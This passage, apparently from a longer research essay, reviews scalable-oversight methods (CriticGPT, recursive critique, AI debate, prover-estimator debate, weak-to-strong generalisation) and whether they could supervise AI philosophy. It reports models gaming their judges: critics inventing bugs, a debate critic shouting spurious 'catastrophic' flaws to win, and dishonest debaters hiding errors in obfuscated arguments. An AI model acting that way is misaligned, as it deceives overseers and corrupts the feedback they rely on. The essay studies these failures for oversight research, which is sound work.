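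*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended model-written criticism from summaries to computer code. Its model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so that raters knew what a good critique should find. Without inserted bugs, raters agreed less and the critics were worse.

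On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated as flawless. People who reviewed the answers it flagged substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques. Part of this difference may be because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. Models have improved greatly since then.

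Philosophers could similarly take a careful paper, change the meaning of a key term halfway through, record the change, and reward critics that find it. This would give philosophy a partial answer key, covering only the flaws that philosophers know how to plant. McAleese and colleagues also warn that the bugs they inserted differed from natural ones.

The record of the flaw is important because it lets us check a judge's reasons as well as the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies check whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, but few check whether the judge found the real error. A judge could reject the Aunt Dahlia argument by attacking premise 1, when the flaw is elsewhere, and still get full marks for the verdict. The same mistake could lead the judge to reject a sound argument. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets cover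 medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, but not philosophy.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model might detect a flaw without being able to explain it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the probability the model gave that each summary was flawed. The second used the model's critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was.

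Choosing by probability gave better summaries, by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. On simpler tasks, detection was ahead for a logic puzzle, but explanation was ahead for addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. They also mention a less interesting possible cause of such gaps, which is that a model may associate a writer's style with frequent mistakes.

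People have the same difficulty in philosophy. Bertrand Russell said it is easier to feel sure that the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God, is fallacious than to find the fallacy. A philosopher can question a colleague who has that feeling until the reason becomes clear. If a model outputs an 80% chance of a flaw and nothing else, it might have detected a real error, or it might just have learned that readers dislike the conclusion. The judge trained on LMCA ratings has this limitation because it gives a rating with no explanation.

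### Critiques of critiques

When people cannot tell whether a critique is right, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. At the first level, a person saw two other people's answers and reasoning, then gave a verdict. At the second level, a person also saw two first-level critiques, and so on.

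On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for unaided answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. Much of this gain came from pooling people's work. A majority vote among seven unaided answers, which took about as much effort as one third-level critique, was right 86% of the time, about eight percentage points less often than answers at the third level.

The benefit was less consistent when a model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and critiques and people judged only the last level. On harder mathematics questions, people were right 44% of the time on their own and 69% after seeing the model's answers. Their accuracy was 70% with one level of model-written critiques and 66% with two.

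Models that worked without people gained little from the extra levels. A smaller Qwen model's verdict was correct about 56% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong answer, and about 1% of the time when both were wrong. Today's models are much stronger, but a critic that only compares answers will still miss an error they share. In philosophy, two essays can easily rest on the same false assumption.

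A similar method has already produced excellent results in mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to predict experts' scores for proofs, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| for predicting *s*′ when the expert gave *s*. The verifier could get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score but inventing the errors. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

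They then trained a proof writer against the verifier and used its harder proofs to improve the verifier. In the last two rounds, the models labelled all the training proofs without people, by verifying each proof many times and voting on whether the objections were real. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and mathematicians checked its proofs.

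The labelling rule, which counts a proof as correct if repeated attempts find no legitimate objection, would work badly in philosophy. Almost every philosophy paper faces an objection that some competent philosopher considers legitimate, so a strict checker would fail nearly all of them. A lenient checker would have to decide which objections are fatal, and philosophers often disagree about that. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares each critique of a proof with an expert's record of the first fatal error. LMCA's expert ratings could provide a similar check in philosophy, though only for short critiques.

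Reviews of scientific papers are closer to the philosophical case. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct than the human ones, and AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than human reviews did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a second model looked for problems in the AI-written reviews for the AI conference AAAI-26.

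A shared helper can also make its readers agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI rated its own critique at 8 and found no faults in it. If the philosophers on a panel all use the same helper, their agreement may mostly reflect which issues it raised.

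### How many rounds?

Each round adds another chance of failure, but it also lets a judge assess a model only slightly stronger than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyse this trade-off with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If the judge has rating *E*ⱼ and the model that tries to fool it has rating *E*ₘ, the judge succeeds with probability

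*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₘ − *E*ⱼ)/400))

Every round has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the rounds' probabilities. A judge's rating for catching deception can differ from its rating for deceiving, even though both depend on general ability.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first judge in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point to both ratings. The chance of overall success then depends on whether judging is easier than fooling the judge:

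| Rounds | Judge has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four rounds are far better than one. Without it, extra rounds only make things worse.

Engels and colleagues also estimated success from experiments in which a judge watched two models argue. They predicted 51.7% for a gap of 400 points, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and less for larger gaps. The product formula treats the rounds as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in one round could make errors in the next more or less likely.

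### Is judging easier than producing in philosophy?

Gettier's paper is a good example of work that is easier to judge than to produce. Few people could have invented the ten-coins case, but a student can understand it in a few minutes and see the problem with the definition. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that it is easier to recognise that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good than to do philosophy at that level. Carlsmith's observation that philosophers largely agree about which work is of top quality also supports this.

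However, recognising that work is good does not show that its conclusion is true. Many philosophers admire Parfit's arguments but reject his views, and the field's long-running disagreements suggest that conclusions are much harder to judge than the quality of the work.

The difficulty also depends on what the reader has to judge. A reader can reject a definition after accepting a single counterexample, but to accept the definition they need confidence that no counterexample exists, including ones nobody has thought of. Helpers can search for more cases, but how much a failed search should reassure the reader depends on how good the helpers are at finding counterexamples.

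Sometimes the helper's question leads back to the original one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of climate policy, where judging a proposal requires economic forecasts, and those forecasts may depend on the effects of climate change. In ethics, judging a theory may require knowing whether intuitions about cases are evidence, and people often defend their answer to that question with further intuitions about cases.

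The Gettier and Parfit examples also come from human authors, who have far fewer chances than a model in training to learn which errors their readers miss. So the argument that philosophy is easier to judge than to write is strongest for single objections, and weaker for whole theories written by a model trained on its judges' approval.

### Wei Dai's question to Jan Leike

Leike's post about OpenAI's plans led to an exchange on this problem in December 2022. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about philosophy and AI safety, commented on *[Link] Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*. Dai reasoned that if alignment research involves philosophical problems, OpenAI would have to either automate philosophy too or wait for human philosophers, and asked whether Leike expected to automate it.

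Dai saw two ways it could fail. AI might not become good enough at philosophy in time, or it might lead people to accept wrong conclusions. Dai thinks people are prone to accepting bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress together over the long run. AI could make people more prone to accepting bad ideas and disrupt that collective progress.

Leike answered that he was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research, because evaluation is often much harder in philosophy and he was "not sure that it's always easier than generation". He could easily picture a "highly charismatic AI-written manifesto" that was persuasive and very hard to refute, whereas he thought false claims about mathematics, algorithms or data would be easier to expose. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. He counted much of decision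 theory as part of a model's capabilities, and thought that people mainly concerned with the long-term future could leave questions about which beings matter morally until later.

Dai guessed that the plan was to use recursive reward modelling, starting with easier kinds of reasoning and working up to philosophy. He asked Leike how likely this was to work, to clearly fail, or to seem to work while "persuasive but wrong arguments" fooled people. If it clearly failed, people might find out only when AI matched or exceeded humans at everything except philosophy.

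Dai also objected to postponing the moral questions, because the view that the long-term future matters most might be wrong and because AIs or people would soon argue persuasively that AIs deserve legal rights. He suggested training models on all the required kinds of reasoning in parallel, so that slow progress in philosophy would serve as an early warning. He noted that this would help with a clear failure, but that he would still worry about persuasive errors.

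Leike thought it unlikely that people judging proposals for alignment research would never accept a bad one. He was generally optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them. Even if the weaker claim is true, Dai's third outcome could still occur, because a judge can be better than the writer on average and still approve some persuasive errors.

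The Conceptual Reasoning Index now provides something like the early warning that Dai wanted. It is less useful for detecting the third outcome, because a model could learn to judge short critiques well and still write long arguments that fool its readers. Planting known errors in papers would be a more direct test. If philosophers with helpers keep approving those papers, the method is failing, even if the philosophers feel more confident.

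### The escalating ladder

In a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a training plan based on the idea that people can recognise philosophy above their own level. Philosophers grade a first generation of models, and developers use the grades to make the models more competent. Those models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, a person still gives the ratings, with help from models.

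Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to reward skill rather than agreement. A very wrong conclusion can still count against an argument, because anyone who concludes that the Earth is flat has probably reasoned badly. But philosophers disagree about which conclusions are that bad. For example, Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a disputed puzzle about probability and memory loss. A grader who is equally sure of the opposite answer may mistake a good argument against it for a bad one.

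Even a slight preference in the grader can have a large effect. Suppose a model's essays are split evenly between two sides of a question and are equally good on both, but the grader gives one side an extra 0.05 points out of 1. Under the simple reinforcement learning update rule used earlier, that side's share grows from 50% to about 95% in 60 steps. The next generation then learns from a grader that almost always takes that side. Developers could test for this preference by giving graders pairs of essays that experts consider equally good but that reach opposite conclusions.

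Errors can also compound across generations of models. If each generation has a 90% chance of preserving the standard it inherited, the chance that five in a row do so is 59%. Shao and colleagues could ask mathematicians to check the final proofs, since a mathematician can reject a false proof however good its writer is. Philosophers could likewise rate samples from every generation, but if the models surpass them, a disagreement could mean that either the models or the philosophers are wrong.

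As a check, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. Their agreement is good evidence only if they would be unlikely to converge on a mistake. Suppose they would agree on an answer 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Their agreement then favours the answer by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. If learning from the same texts and philosophers raised the rate of agreement on a false answer to 60%, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. Starting the ladders from philosophers with opposed views would make agreement more informative, but probably rarer.

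The ladders might also never converge. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would only produce better defences of both views. The reply is that people already know some philosophical truths that logic alone does not settle, so whatever gave them that knowledge might work for models too. One example is that logical positivism is false. The positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it can be verified or is true by definition, and critics pointed out that this principle seems to fail its own test. Skilled argument did help to end that debate, but few moral theories fail their own test in this way.

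Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could in principle answer the major moral questions correctly. The post treats the ladder as one possible route, but the most promising, according to the post, is arguably Carl Shulman's proposal to select ways of reasoning by their success on checkable questions.

Researchers could test a short ladder at a level where experts can still judge the results. Recchia and colleagues describe sandwiching, a method for studying oversight using models that are better than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. Undergraduates could grade the first generation of models, and models could grade the next two. Professional philosophers would then rate essays from all three generations, without knowing which generation wrote each essay, and compare the models' grades with their own. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers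 as better than those of most undergraduates and somewhat worse than those of doctoral students, so the experiment could start with existing models.

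## Debate between models

In recursive reward modelling, a helper may leave out the flaw that matters, and no other model is rewarded for pointing it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other before a human judge, so that each can win by exposing what the other got wrong or left out.

Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one model gains, the other loses. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only a model's opening answer.

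Irving and colleagues give the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it predicts will change the judge's mind.

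Each model attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said instead of listing everything good or bad about the two places, so the judge follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. If both models argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because the loser would have taken a better path if there had been one. Similarly, a beginner watching two professionals play Go can see who won without understanding the moves.

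### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. Bob asks Alice for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After at most 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that.

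Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks finished answers is limited to problems whose solutions are quick to verify, such as sudoku puzzles.

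The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. For real models and people, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test for each kind of question. In their first test, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. However, the liar could not misreport a pixel, and philosophical debates rarely end in a fact that neither side can misreport.

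### When the last premise is an intuition

Alice and Bob debate whether you would survive if a machine recorded every detail of your body, destroyed it and built an exact copy on Mars. Alice says you would, because the person on Mars would have your memories, plans and character, and that is enough. Bob objects that the machine could have built two such people, who could not both be you. Alice replies that in that case neither would be you, but a single copy would be. Bob answers that your survival would then depend on whether the machine had also built a copy on Venus, and that it cannot depend on whether someone else exists.

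The dispute has narrowed from personal identity in general to Bob's last premise, so the judge can ignore souls, brains and most of the literature. But philosophers disagree about this premise too. Bernard Williams defended a principle of this kind, and Robert Nozick rejected it.

If 60% of judges share Bob's intuition, Bob wins 60% of the debates that get this far. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes as one remedy for individual judges' biases. If 101 independent judges voted, Bob would win about 98% of the time, whether or not the majority's intuition is true. Training would then teach Alice to say from the start that you don't survive.

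A better outcome might be for Alice to say that the answer depends on Bob's premise and that the debate cannot settle it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. For a philosopher, this conditional answer could be the most useful result of the debate. But pleading ignorance could become a way to win every time. Developers would notice if models did this constantly, but they might not notice when a model did it on a question that had an answer Bob failed to find.

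### Errors that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people debated physics questions in front of other people. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but in which neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The ancient paradox of the heap is an example. It assumes that ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. It follows that the single grain left after 9,999 removals is a heap. Bob knows that this conclusion is false, but he cannot say which removal destroyed the heap. On one theory of vagueness, exactly one of the 9,999 steps is false and nobody can know which. Bob can only guess if the judge asks him to identify the false step.

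Barnes and Christiano also give a method for making such arguments. A debater defending a false claim F picks a claim A that nobody can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using another unsettled claim. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

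An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because it may also have 1,024 steps and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong. Almost every step the judge samples from either argument will be correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They add that experts can justifiably believe many things they could not prove step by step to a layperson. Russell described the same problem in his remark about the ontological argument. A debater who is sure there is a fallacy but can't find it may lose to one who denies there is one.

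They had more success against shifting meanings. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no record of what was said after it was saved. If the meaning of "pain" shifts during Alice's argument about octopuses, Bob can ask an earlier copy what the word meant at that point.

### Prover-estimator debate

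*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues keep debate to a short path through the argument and let Bob, the estimator, doubt an argument without locating its error.

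Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable they are, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice's reward is

*a* · (*h* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, *h* is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Alice earns rewards for showing that Bob's probability for a claim does not fit his probabilities for its parts.

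Bob can now answer the argument about the heap. He says that each step is about 99.99% likely to be true, but that one of them is certainly false. If Alice picks a step at random and says "too low", she will nearly always be right and gain 0.0001. About once in 10,000 tries she will pick the false step and lose almost a full point, so on average she gains nothing. In practice she would have to group the steps, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he considers together.

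An honest Alice can win if she can answer every question her breakdown raises and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice concludes that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. For a deduction with 50 essential premises, ρ is 50, because a 1% chance of error in each premise could add up to a 50% chance that one fails.

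The method saves a lot of checking only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. It therefore suits a philosophical case with many separate lines of support better than a long deduction. If Alice has no stable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

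The theorem also treats the person's final judgements as the truth. In the debate about the copy on Mars, Bob would do best to give the disputed premise a probability of 0.6, the share of judges who accept it. This would show that the judges are divided, which a simple win for Bob would hide, but it is a prediction about the judges rather than an estimate of how likely the premise is to be true.

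Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*) built the first complete version of debate with trained language models, for questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report that the incentives can go wrong even when the rewards are carefully designed to follow the theory.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Most early experiments gave the debaters a story and asked a judge, who could not read it, to choose between two answers to a question about it. In 2022, short debates did not help the judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared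 with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

These comparisons with an adviser make debate look better than it should, because the experimenters told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 study happened because the human adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

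It matters even more that the story was hidden from the judge, because an honest debater could win by quoting the sentence that settled the question. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic, which is a fairer test because the proposer had chosen that solution itself.

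The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one pair where the critic made no difference, the judge had worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, adds a mathematical test and reports that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

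People's existing beliefs are another obstacle. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

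This is encouraging, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A separate vote, weighted by people's confidence after the debate, reached 65.3%. An earlier study by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), on contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, also found that debate helped people more than an adviser did.

Models were less reliable judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief in advance, debate tended to reinforce it. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A developer who replaces human judges with a model to save money can't assume that the model will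 benefit from debate as people do.

### Training models to debate

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge with a particular answer, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Earlier attempts at such training had shown no significant gain, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that it made judges more accurate. The larger question is whether debate prevents reward hacking.

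In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with competition mathematics. One model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them for this training.

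Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy high matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but giving Alice a rebuttal made up for this.

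The training worked only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every time. Even with the limit, Bob wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaw, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plain-language account of the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment in which the solutions improved even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

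Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because they keep only Alice's first answer and want it to withstand the strongest possible attack. This makes sense for producing solutions, but without changes Bob would be a poor critic of a philosopher's draft, because he gets no reward for admitting that an argument is sound.

### Debate about philosophical questions

Two philosophers discussing personal identity can usually read the same books and consider the same cases. Neither has a hidden passage to quote, so the results from 2023 and 2024 provide little evidence about such a discussion. Even Carro and colleagues' debaters could tell people new facts, such as that supersonic airliners had carried passengers.

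A strong debater can still think of something the judge has missed. Gettier thought of the ten-coins case, a counterexample to the old definition of knowledge, even though nothing had been hidden from the philosophers who accepted that definition. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are the closest to this situation, because their critic also had to find flaws in something the judge could see. They suggest that debate will help in philosophy if the critic notices more than the judge and the judge checks the criticism.

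Checking is harder in philosophy. A judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but can only test a counterexample like Gettier's against intuition. A debater can sway that intuition with a vivid story or a loaded description, which are much harder to recognise as tricks than capital letters. The opponent can retell the case in neutral words, which is an advantage of debate over a single adviser. But if judges respond more to the vivid version, training will teach both models to write vividly.

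A word limit would also be a bigger problem in philosophy than in mathematics. Gettier's case fits easily into 150 words, but an objection that rests on many small considerations may not. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise such considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations can be added together, but are unsure about other cases. It is harder still when the considerations share assumptions.

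Researchers could test debate on philosophy without knowing the answers to philosophical questions. Experts agree fairly well about the quality of individual critiques, so students could rate some of the critiques in LMCA, read a short debate about each one and rate it again. If debate helps, their ratings should move closer to the experts'. Another group should get a single adviser who can present both sides, since the advisers in these experiments all argued for one answer. To measure the effect of rhetoric, the researchers could repeat the test with debaters trained to win the students' approval and see whether the ratings still moved toward the experts'.

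## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to philosophy

Splitting questions, writing critiques and holding debates are attempts to improve the judgements that training relies on. Developers could instead train a model only on problems whose answers they can check, and count on the skill carrying over to philosophy. Nobody would have to grade essays on free will during training, so the model would have no judge of philosophy to fool. But it would be difficult to find out whether the skill had carried over.

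### Training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "true task", which developers care about, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts these results well may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may have learned only to predict their results.

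In philosophy, the true task might be deciding whether a new argument about the moral status of insects succeeds. Possible proxies include proving theorems, forecasting events and finding a change of meaning that someone has deliberately inserted into a paper.

Developers can confirm that training on a proxy has worked only by grading the model on the true task, which they used the proxy to avoid. Indirect signs, such as how often reviewers accept a model's essays, are weak evidence. Suppose two models do equally well on the proxy, but 80% of the first model's essays are sound and only 50% of the second's. If reviewers accept 80% of sound essays and 60% of unsound ones, they will accept 76% of the first model's essays and 70% of the second's. They would need about 850 essays from each model to detect this difference reliably. If the second model's unsound essays are as persuasive as its sound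 ones, reviewers will accept 80% of its essays, which is more than they accept from the better model.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to tell whether training on a proxy generalises to the true task. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it without grading the true task, or they could get better at grading that task. The grading could be slow and expensive, since developers would use it only to check the result of cheaper training on the proxy. So a proxy reduces the need for oversight methods like debate but doesn't remove it.

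People sometimes cite models' good writing as evidence that training on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Human feedback on similar tasks better explains why models write well, and such feedback is unreliable on tasks that people judge badly.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related kind of transfer, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The small model stood in for humans who supervise a model more capable than themselves.

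Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between *w* and *c*. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, a task closer to judging philosophy.

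A strong model can outdo its supervisor because it already has much of the relevant ability, and even flawed labels indicate which ability to use. A model trained on the ratings of fallible philosophers might therefore learn what makes an argument good without learning all their mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be especially easy for a strong model to imitate, because it has been trained on so much human writing.

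By 2026, AI agents were doing research of this kind, searching for methods that score well on measures like the share of the gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design the measures too, and warn that a subtle flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

Calculating both *s* and *c* requires correct answers. Philosophy has none, but an experiment could use LMCA's expert ratings instead. Researchers could train one copy of a strong model on undergraduates' ratings of critiques and another on experts' ratings, then see how far the first copy closes the gap between the undergraduates and the second copy. This would show whether a model can learn expert judgement from weaker judges, but not whether it can surpass the experts.

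### What recent progress shows about transfer

In results posted online in 2026, a researcher asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the digit-recognition experiment from the original debate paper, and graded three attempts by each model against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A typical late mistake was a missing minus sign, which turned the contest between the two debaters into a cooperative game.

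The researcher suggests that the same could be happening on tasks that are hard to verify. Models' research ideas might be improving steadily without yet being good enough for anyone to use, and the early attempts at the digit experiment were so bad that the task itself would have looked impossible to check. This is a good reason not to infer a lack of progress from useless output. A correct reproduction is fairly easy to define, though, so the experiment shows how coarse grading can hide progress but gives little evidence about whether skill carries over to tasks without a known standard.

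Rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are more relevant. AI companies have recently put much of their effort into mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, yet their models have become better at judging philosophical critiques. Transfer from the checkable tasks would explain this, but so would larger models, better training text, human feedback, or training on philosophy itself. Some companies' best general models scored below their less capable ones, so any transfer must be uneven. Two of the index's three parts have answers that a program can score, which makes them more like the training tasks than like writing a philosophy paper.

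The direct evidence from training experiments is mixed. For example, training a model on formal problems about rules and exceptions improved its results on some tests in ordinary language but not on another. A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of one model on only mathematics and code for different lengths of time, then test each copy on LMCA. Scores that rose with the amount of training would be good evidence of transfer, at least to judging short critiques.

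### Proofs about ethics

Some philosophical work is itself checkable. An impossibility theorem proves that several attractive principles cannot all be true, and a proof checker can confirm it. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has well-known examples. Consider three populations, where a welfare of 100 is an excellent life and anything above 0 is worth living:

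| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| B | 1 million at 101, and 199 million at 0.1 | 120.9 million |
| Z | 200 million at 1 | 200 million |

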